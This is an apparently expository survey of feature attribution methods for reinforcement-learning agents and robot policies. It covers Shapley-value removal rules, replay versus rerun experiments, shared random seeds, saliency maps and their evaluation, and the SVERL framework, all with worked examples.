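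Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed that this freedom can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. In a second experiment, they created data with 20 features in which an outlier's first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector identified every outlier correctly, but the marginal rule failed to give those five features the highest scores in a quarter of explanations when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule made far fewer errors.

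Which rule is better depends on what the analyst wants to know. If an engineer worries that the second sensor might fail, the "impossible" inputs matter, because a broken sensor would produce them. The marginal scores of 5.5 and −5 would be a useful warning that the policy takes extreme actions when its sensors disagree. If an auditor wants to know whether decisions follow the information in a feature, including information that reaches the policy through other inputs, the conditional rule is more suitable, although its scores don't show which inputs the policy uses.

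Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional rule for agents. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that the marginal rule's property of giving unused features a score of zero rarely matters because neural networks use every input a little. The second argument is weaker, because a feature with a tiny influence gets a tiny marginal score but can still get a large conditional score. Many earlier studies of agents used the marginal rule without discussing the choice, because they applied the SHAP software directly to a policy or value function.

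Researchers still disagree about which rule to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, apply the marginal rule by default. Blöbaum and Minorics later moved towards a compromise. Their 2023 paper with Taufiq, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still sets inputs but evaluates the model only on realistic ones. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for which features cause which. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ also changes $x_1$, and each scores 0.25. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_1$ scores 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0. All these rules give the same scores when the features are independent, but an agent's readings rarely are. In *Local Additive Feature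 Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask researchers to report which rule they used.

### Removal from an agent that keeps acting

Both rules draw substitutes from recorded states, which depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a drone brakes whenever its rangefinder reports an obstacle within 5 metres. Obstacles are that close in half of the states it visits, regardless of its other readings. In a state where the drone brakes, hiding the rangefinder lowers the probability of braking from 1 to 0.5, so the rangefinder's leave-one-out score is 0.5. Engineers then retrain the drone to keep its distance, and obstacles come that close in only a tenth of its states. The score rises to 0.9, although the drone still follows the same braking rule.

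Scores therefore need updating whenever the policy changes, and substitutes taken from another agent's recordings can be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network to do the substitution. It receives the known features, with an out-of-range marker for each missing one, and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states share the same known features, so its best prediction is the average of the policy's action probabilities over those states, as the conditional rule requires. When the policy changes, the network can continue learning instead of starting again.

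An agent's memory can also restore what the analyst removes. Many image-based policies receive the last few frames stacked together so that they can detect motion. With a stack of four, each frame is part of four consecutive inputs. If the analyst erases a stone from the newest frame at step 53, the three older frames may still show it, and the original version of frame 53 returns at step 54 unless the analyst edits it there too. A policy with an internal memory may have stored information about the stone several steps earlier. The current image might then get a low score only because the policy had the same information elsewhere. To remove the stone completely, the analyst has to edit every frame that shows it and recompute the memory from the first of them. Language-model agents have the same problem when they quote a tool's result in a later message.

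The analyst must also decide how long to remove the feature. If the quadrotor's camera is covered for one step, a tenth of a second, the quadrotor may recover at the next image, but covering the camera for the whole flight could make it crash. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues define a local version, which hides features whenever the agent is in one chosen state, and a global version, which hides them in every state. In both cases, they run the altered policy and measure its return.

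When a feature is removed for many time steps, the analyst also has to choose how often to draw a new substitute. Drawing a random altitude ten times a second resembles sensor noise, and its effects may average out, while holding one wrong altitude for the whole flight resembles a stuck sensor and could steer the drone steadily into the ground. The conditional rule can also have no data to draw from, because a drone without its true altitude reading may reach places that the original never visited, where no recorded state matches the remaining readings.

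### Frozen replay and closed-loop reruns

If the target is the outcome of a run, the score also depends on what the agent does after the change. In a frozen replay, the analyst changes a feature and keeps the agent's recorded actions as they were. In a closed-loop rerun, the analyst changes a feature and runs the simulation again, so that the agent reacts to the change. With primes marking the changed run,

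$$\text{frozen replay:}\quad s'_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s'_t, a_t, x'_t),$$

$$\text{closed-loop rerun:}\quad a'_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o'_t, x'_t), \qquad s'_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s'_t, a'_t, x'_t).$$

Suppose a gust pushes a drone to the right, the controller steers left to compensate, and the drone lands safely. The analyst then removes the gust. In a frozen replay, the drone still steers left, with no wind to counter, and hits a wall. The crash target goes from 0 to 1, so the gust's leave-one-out score is −1, as if the gust had prevented a crash. In a closed-loop rerun, the drone flies straight and lands safely, so the gust's score is 0.

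Both scores are correct. Frozen replay measures the gust's effect on a drone that would have carried out the same commands with or without it. This separates the physics from the agent's response, which helps when checking, for example, whether a stronger gust would have overpowered the steering the drone actually applied. The closed-loop rerun measures the gust's effect on the drone and its controller together, which a tester needs to know to judge whether the drone would have been safer in calm weather. The contrast resembles Mahale's distinction between the direct and total effects of a step.

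Frozen replay can't attribute an outcome to the agent's observations. A camera image affects a flight only through the agent's actions, so if those stay fixed, every image scores zero. The sensor bias in the opening example would score zero too, even though the drone lands safely without it.

Both experiments need a simulator, because a flight log contains only what happened. With a log and the policy, an analyst can work out what the drone would have done at step 53 if the image had been different, but not where it would have gone next. The simulator has to restart from the same state and reproduce the original run when the analyst changes nothing. Errors in the simulator cause errors in the scores, especially if the agent reacts to a change by flying into conditions the simulator models badly. For a language-model agent, the simulator includes copies of its tools and databases, so that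 a rerun doesn't refund a customer twice.

### Shared random seeds

Chance can make two runs differ even if the removed feature had no effect. Analysts reduce this noise by giving both runs the same random seed, the starting number that determines a generator's whole sequence of random numbers. Let $Y^{(0)}$ be the outcome of the original run and $Y^{(1)}$ the outcome after the change. With $M$ pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

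$$\frac{1}{M}\Bigl(\operatorname{Var}(Y^{(1)}) + \operatorname{Var}(Y^{(0)}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(0)})\Bigr).$$

Shared randomness reduces the variance by making the covariance positive. Suppose a drone crashes in 50% of runs with a gust and 40% without it. With separate seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is $0.49/M$, so a standard error of 0.01 requires 4,900 pairs. If, with shared seeds, every flight that crashes without the gust also crashes with it, the variance falls to $0.09/M$, and 900 pairs are enough.

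Using the same seed doesn't guarantee this benefit. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that an ordinary generator produces numbers in sequence, so the number each event gets depends on how many draws came before it. If the simulator draws one random number for the gust's strength, removing the gust means one draw fewer, and every later event gets a number that was used for a different event in the original run. For example, the sensor noise at step 51 might get the number that previously set the wind.

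Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "sensor noise, step 51". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) uses matched random numbers in disease simulations and reports that they meaningfully reduce the variance of the differences between runs. Some events will still occur in only one run. If a drone crashes in one run but not in the other, the later gusts occur only in the run where it keeps flying.

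Misaligned random numbers don't bias an average over many runs, but they undermine claims about a single run, such as "this drone would have landed without the gust". The crash may have disappeared only because the later sensor noise changed. Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo-like check. For the drone, the analyst could add a gust of zero strength, which uses a random draw but doesn't move the drone. If the flight changes, the random numbers are misaligned, although an unchanged flight doesn't prove that they will stay aligned after a real change.

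## Attributing one decision to the current observation

When an agent's observation is an image, analysts usually display each pixel's importance score in a heat map called a saliency map. The target is the network's output for a single frame, so the analyst needs no simulator and doesn't have to choose between frozen replay and a closed-loop rerun. Researchers developed most saliency methods for agents between 2016 and 2019, mainly on agents that play Atari games. Robotics researchers now apply the simpler methods to policies that control robot arms.

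### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A gradient map shows the size of each pixel's gradient score, with the output for the chosen action as the target $y$. Gradient maps were the main visual tool for deep reinforcement learning until *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) criticised their quality. The small change that most affects the output often alters pixels in a pattern that could never appear in the game, so the map can be hard to relate to anything on the screen.

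Gradients also vanish when a decision is already certain. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, address this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x^0$ to the current input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose a drone's probability of braking rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an obstacle signal rises from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 1 for stronger signals. At a signal of 1, the gradient is 0. On the path from a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1 and the signal's score is 1, the full increase in braking probability. The scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline $x^0$. The averaged slopes in the opening example, which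 matched the Shapley values, were integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

The method rests on two axioms. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if changing it alone from the baseline changes the output. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that give the same output for every input. The scores still depend on the baseline, which causes the difficulties described in the previous section. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) also object in *Explain Your Move* that gradient methods rely on changes with no physical meaning and can't explain programs that aren't differentiable, such as the chess engine Stockfish.

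### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues replaced infinitely small changes with a visible one. Their agents received greyscale frames of 80 × 80 pixels and had an internal memory. To score position $(i,j)$ in frame $I_t$, they blurred the area around it:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j).$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. If the ball in Pong is at that position, the blur makes its location less certain without adding a new object. They then ran the network on the original frames $I_{1:t}$ and on $I'_{1:t}$, in which only the latest frame was altered, and computed one score for the policy and one for the value estimate:

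$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\bigl\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\|^2, \qquad S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\bigl(V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2.$$

The vector $\pi_u$ contains the logits, which the softmax function turns into action probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scoring only every fifth pixel in each direction saves time by reducing the number of blurred frames from 6,400 to 256. Because the differences are squared, the scores don't show whether a region made an action more or less likely.

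One Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the policy map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because the game was deterministic. However, the ball's low score on the map doesn't show that the agent ignored it, because the agent's memory still contained the ball's earlier positions.

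The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred action and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. Both groups played at or above human level and looked alike, but their maps clearly differed, with high scores on the added pixels for the agents whose pixels encoded the expert's action. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong shortcut, but weaker evidence for the explanations of Pong, where nobody knew the answer in advance.

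### Scores for objects and for the chosen action

Pixels are a poor unit for explaining decisions in games with objects such as balls, ghosts and paddles. In 2018, Iyer and colleagues proposed finding objects by matching parts of the screen to stored images, then painting over one object at a time with the background colour. An object's score is $Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$, where $s'$ is the state with that object painted over and $\hat a$ is the chosen action. This is a leave-one-out score whose target is the action's expected return.

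Puri and colleagues found that both this score and the blur-based one highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move, so both earlier methods give the queen a high score. Removing a black pawn on c6 mainly improves a different move, bishop to b4, and this also changes the policy.

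Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), therefore compares actions with each other. It first turns the expected returns into relative preferences with a softmax:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

A feature that shifts every $Q$ by the same amount gives $\Delta p = 0$. SARFA then applies the softmax to the other actions alone, giving $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how far removing the feature changes the preferences among them:

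$$D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{rem}}(s',\cdot)\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s,\cdot)\bigr), \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a drone can fly left, straight or right, with expected returns of 5, 4 and 0, and it flies left. The table shows the effect of removing one feature at a time. The squared-change column uses the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, with the returns as logits.

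| Removed feature | Returns after removal (left, straight, right) | Squared change | Change in $Q$ of left | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge | 1, 0, −4 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Gap on the left | 1, 4, 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Wall on the right | 5, 4, 8 | 32 | 0 | 0.32 |

Removing either the gap or the wall lowers the preference for left from 0.73 to 0.05, so $\Delta p$ is 0.68 for both. Without the gap, the other two actions keep their relative preferences, so $K$ is 1. Without the wall, right overtakes straight, which raises $D$ to 3.86 and lowers $K$ to 0.21.

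SARFA deliberately reduces the wall's score, which suits an analyst who wants to know what makes flying left attractive (the gap), but not one who wants to know why the drone went left *rather than right* (the wall). The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't change which action has the highest expected return, but it would change the softmax and therefore $\Delta p$ and $K$. The formula is only meaningful when $\Delta p$ is positive, because otherwise $S$ can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1.

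Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by asking three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the earlier methods did. Its maps therefore agree with expert opinion about the move, but that may differ from how Stockfish found it. Like leave-one-out scores, SARFA can miss two pieces when either could serve the same purpose. It also can't score an empty square, although an open line can be the main reason for a move.

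### From a map to a testable claim

By 2019, researchers were regularly using saliency maps to explain what agents had learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how well the maps supported these explanations. Of 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods, 11 made claims based on the maps, 46 in total. All 46 claims treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

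Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for each claim. It states which concepts are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from that representation. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall to reach the top. In this form, the usual claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

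They tested such claims by changing the state of the game rather than editing the image of it. Their tool, Toybox, reimplements several Atari games so that an experimenter can move a brick or an enemy and the game then draws the screen as usual. The network therefore sees a complete, valid screen rather than one with a blurred patch. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made gradient, blur-based and object maps for each change.

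One experiment in Breakout shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed salient wherever it was, but its saliency was weaker after shifts to the left and stronger after shifts to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

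In saliency maps of Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route, because in a deterministic game each score corresponds to a certain stage. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers at intervals, kept it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps, by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. For object saliency maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

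In Amidar, an enemy's distance from the player had little effect on how bright the enemy appeared in the agent's saliency maps. Enemies had seemed brighter when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness. In the blur-based maps, nearer enemies were slightly brighter, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the enemies were moved experimentally, those correlations ranged only from −0.13 to 0.13, so the weak relation in ordinary play probably came from something else that varied with distance.

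Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. They can suggest a hypothesis, but confirming it takes an experiment. In Amidar, the map correctly suggested that the score mattered, since changing it hurt the agent's play, but the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. The Breakout result doesn't necessarily mean that the map was wrong. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only in their usual place would produce the same pattern, so the map could be accurate even though the general claim about tunnels was wrong.

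### Testing the maps themselves

A map can fail in a more basic way than by inviting a wrong story, because it may not reflect the network at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every image region with a substantial influence on the output, and no others. Researchers have several tests for this, mostly from image classification:

- Parameter randomisation replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.
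- Deletion removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how quickly the output falls. Insertion starts with a fully altered image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.
- Retraining removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains a new model. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking in this test.

Each test has weaknesses. A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the weights but may still be incorrect. Deletion and insertion results depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and retraining creates a different model, as the previous section explained. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that imperceptible changes to an image can alter some maps, which matters if someone might try to mislead an auditor.

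*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the randomisation and insertion tests to the blur-based method, SARFA, occlusion with a black square, LIME and RISE. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. RISE hides random areas and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The agents, trained on four Atari games, were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate $Q$ for every action.

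Randomising the network changed most maps considerably. The blur-based method was an exception because its maps depended little on the output layer, which influences the action most directly. Using a black patch instead of blur hardly helped, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions helped a great deal, which supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues.

For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues took 1,000 states from each game and restored 84 pixels at a time. They measured both $Q$ and the advantage, which is the value of an action relative to the value of the state. No method was best in every case. When the hidden pixels were black, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games, while occlusion did best on $Q$ in two. In the maps they inspected, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, although all the other methods regularly did. The displayed score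 is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but it is little help in choosing between actions.

When the hidden pixels had random colours instead, every method did poorly on the advantage, and in two games random maps beat them all. Huber and colleagues then changed SARFA's removal rule from black patches to noise. SARFA now had the best advantage scores in two games when the hidden pixels had random colours, but fell to about the level of random maps when they were black. This seriously limits what such tests can show, because a method's rank depended on whether its removal rule resembled the one in the test.

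Checking attributions against known answers would avoid this problem. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. The program exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games, so researchers can compare an attribution, such as one from the joystick to a pixel, with the console's known workings. However, this provides known answers only about the console, not about why a trained agent acts as it does.

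### Following saliency through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* responds to Atrey and colleagues by combining saliency maps with controlled comparisons and tests of behaviour. It adds up the saliency on each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averages over a fixed set of 50 inputs rather than interpreting single maps. It calls each object's share of the saliency "attention" and tracks it throughout training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the shares must come from the network.

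Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and works backwards. Each neuron's relevance $R_j$ is divided among the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $q_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

They also repeated the main Atari and Pong comparisons with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

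The first experiment compared four learning algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, while DQN and QR-DQN learn the values of actions. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted their attention towards the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers therefore expected recolouring the bricks to hurt DQN and QR-DQN more. When they tested this, DQN and QR-DQN failed almost completely, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, affected none of the agents.

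The researchers suspected that the cause was the replay buffer, which stores past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers handled recoloured bricks better. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the cause.

The second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. When hitting the second ball earned no reward, A2C agents still gave it some attention and went after it in some trials where they could reach only one ball. When hitting it earned a reward, they attended to it most and chose it most often. The maps therefore revealed preferences that also appeared in the agents' behaviour, including some preference for the unrewarded ball.

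In the third, a simulated human arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. PPO agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position, than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained others with buttons that moved. These agents attended more to the buttons ($p = 0.009$), but the difference was not significant when measured with gradient maps. They also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 instead of 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in whether their buttons moved.

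The Breakout result is the strongest of the three, because the maps predicted which agents would fail and a separate experiment confirmed the prediction. The shares need more caution, since an object can have a large share just because it is large. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its share even in an untrained network. It is therefore safer to compare the same object's share across agents than to compare the shares of different objects in one map.

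### Robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers still explain them with gradients and masks, and often also test whether the robot completes its task. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common test of this kind is to remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure the drop in performance.

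Some papers still use maps mainly as illustrations, as *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) does when comparing network designs. *STAR* (2026) goes further and measures how strongly the action's gradient concentrates on the key object. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) adapts RISE to measure how sensitive a robot's actions are to parts of its camera views.

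*See like a Robot* (2026) combines a gradient map with a removal test. Its policy receives colour images and the 3D coordinates of each visible point. The gradients of the next 25 steps of motion with respect to the coordinates were concentrated on the target object, while those with respect to colour were more spread out. Masking the coordinates of both the target and the robot reduced success on eight pick-and-place tasks from 52.9% to 42.1%. The policy clearly used these coordinates, but because the test masked both together, it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to masking the target.

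A robot can often manage without seeing its target. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) hid different parts of the scene from six robot policies. Hiding the gripper lowered success the most in all six, while most still succeeded fairly often when the target object was hidden. The policies had probably learned where objects usually are, but needed to see the gripper to guide it.

Another approach is to examine the network's attention weights, which control how much information one part of the network takes from another. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked these connections in two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and measured their success rates. On a set of ten long tasks, blocking the path from the images to the actions lowered π0.5's success rate from 93.5% to 0%, while blocking the path from the text lowered it to 39%. On three other sets of tasks, blocking the text path made almost no difference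 to π0.5. OpenVLA failed every task without the text path, but this doesn't show that it relies on words alone. It processes the images before the text, so its text positions may already contain visual information.

These experiments measure success over a whole task, while a saliency map explains one action. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They divided a robot policy's runs on 30 tasks into phases and, in each phase, scored four inputs: two cameras, the robot's sense of its own position, and the instruction. They scored each input once by how much the action changed immediately when they replaced that input, and once by the input's effect on task success in closed-loop reruns, using Shapley values.

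To compare the two kinds of score, they removed the highest-scoring inputs first and measured how much task success fell, on a scale where higher is better. Scores from closed-loop reruns reached 0.81 and scores from immediate changes in movement reached 0.67, compared with 0.28 for a random order. An input can change the next movement a lot without affecting the task, just as a gust may not matter if the controller corrects for it. The test gives the closed-loop scores an advantage because both measure task success. A simple leave-one-out score, also from closed-loop reruns, reached 0.78, which suggests that rerunning the task mattered more than using Shapley values.

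## Separating what drives behaviour, expected return and predicted return

Kim and Park found that an input can change a robot's next movement without affecting whether the robot completes its task. A feature can also help a value estimate predict how well an agent will do, even if the agent never uses that feature. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues proposed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework that separates these effects. Their 2025 version has three targets: behaviour, outcome and prediction. It assumes that the agent observes the full state, so the features are the parts of that state, such as a drone's position and speed.

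### One policy, three targets

SVERL uses the usual Shapley formula for every target and changes only the function $y(C)$. Let $s$ be the state to explain and $C$ the set of known features. Let $S$ be a state drawn at random from the agent's experience, so states it visits more often are more likely to be drawn.

The behaviour target is the probability of an action $a$:

$$y_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \pi_C(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

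This is the conditional rule applied to the policy. The outcome target is the return the agent would get if it had to act on the features in $C$ whenever it was in state $s$, but had full information everywhere else:

$$y_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr], \qquad \mu_C(a \mid s') = \begin{cases} \pi_C(a \mid s) & \text{if } s' = s,\\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

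Any change in this return must come from a change in the agent's behaviour at $s$. The prediction target uses an estimate $\hat V$ of the return, which may belong to the agent or to an outside observer:

$$y_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

Computing an outcome score means withholding the feature from the agent, which may then act differently. For a prediction score, the feature is withheld only from the return estimate, and the agent acts as usual.

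### The road signs

In the road-sign example, each sign shows an arrow and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Suppose the car reads only the arrow and turns at random when it can't see one. At the first junction, hiding the arrow lowers the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5, so the arrow's behaviour score is 0.5 and the distance's is 0. Both outcome scores are 0 because the return is 8 whichever way the car turns.

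At the second junction, the return is 9 if the car sees the arrow. If it doesn't, it drives off the map half the time, so the expected return is $(9 - 1)/2 = 4$. The arrow's attribution is therefore the full difference of 5 points.

This calculation relies on knowing how the car reads signs. SVERL doesn't assume such knowledge and applies the conditional rule instead, which gives different scores. The car only ever passes two signs, so either feature is enough to identify the junction. If the analyst hides the first sign's arrow, the substitute must come from a state with a distance of 10 miles, and the only such state has an arrow pointing right. Hiding one feature changes nothing, hiding both leaves the car turning at random, and the two features share the credit equally:

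| Score under the conditional rule | Arrow, junction 1 | Distance, junction 1 | Arrow, junction 2 | Distance, junction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because the estimate with no features is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9, and either feature lowers it to 8.

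A car that reads only distances would get the same scores as one that reads only arrows, so an engineer can't use the equal split to decide which part of the sign to keep clean. The marginal rule does distinguish the two cars, because it also uses signs that don't exist, such as 10 miles with a left arrow. It gives the arrow-reading car the scores from the first calculation: 0.5 and 0 for behaviour, and 5 and 0 for the outcome at the second junction.

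### Why scores for a value function don't explain performance

Beechey and colleagues argued in 2023 that SHAP scores for a value function don't show which features help the agent do well. The function estimates the return of the agent's original policy, which has access to every feature. An agent that lacked a feature might act differently and get a different return, but the scores leave this change out.

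They demonstrated the problem in a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom row, loses 1 per move and gains 10 for reaching the top row, so its best move is always up. The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle one. In the bottom row, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, which gives that coordinate a prediction score of −0.5. But an agent that always moves up doesn't need to know where it is, so both coordinates have outcome scores of 0.

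Noughts and crosses produces the opposite result. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every position. No square can change that prediction, so all nine prediction scores are 0. Beechey and colleagues examine a position where the agent loses unless it marks the bottom-centre square. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

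Policies and values that never vary are unusual, but the two kinds of score also differed persistently when the 2023 paper compared them in every state of a random grid world with 80 states.

Prediction scores can still correspond to decisions. In a dice game, the player may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each choice the game ends with probability 0.5, paying 1 if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. When the roll is 3 and 6, the 3 has a prediction score of −0.22 and the 6 has a score of 0.23. Across all rolls, a die's score is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction scores might help an agent decide what to change. This works in the dice game because the player can replace a bad feature directly, whereas a drone can't replace a headwind.

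Scores for a feature's effect on behaviour don't measure its effect on performance either. In another grid from the 2023 paper, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move in one state, but the two contributed equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also made the worst move more likely, which a score for the best move alone can't show.

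### Mastermind, Minesweeper and a swapped label

In Mastermind, a player guesses a secret code and receives clues after each guess. Beechey and colleagues used two-letter codes made from A and B, with three guesses and a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. The secret code was AB, and the agent guessed AA on the empty board. The empty bottom row scored highly for behaviour, because it showed that this was the first guess. It scored negatively for prediction, because the agent would probably make more wrong guesses, and zero for outcome, because every first guess is equally good.

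After the guess AA, the clue was that one letter was in the right place, which left AB and BA as possible codes. This clue had positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it led the agent to a sensible next guess, BA. Its prediction score was negative because it implied a lower return than a clue of 0, which would have left only BB.

The Minesweeper example has a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden mines and about 175,000 states. An opened square shows how many mines are next to it. In the two positions that the researchers examined, many squares helped locate one mine, but only one square determined where the other was. That square had the highest scores for both behaviour and outcome, which would have been hard to infer from the agent's moves.

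In the second position, the unopened squares that contained mines had negative outcome scores. The researchers suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. When they checked, the behaviour scores for opening those squares were positive. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because both sets of scores come from the same policy and the same removal rule.

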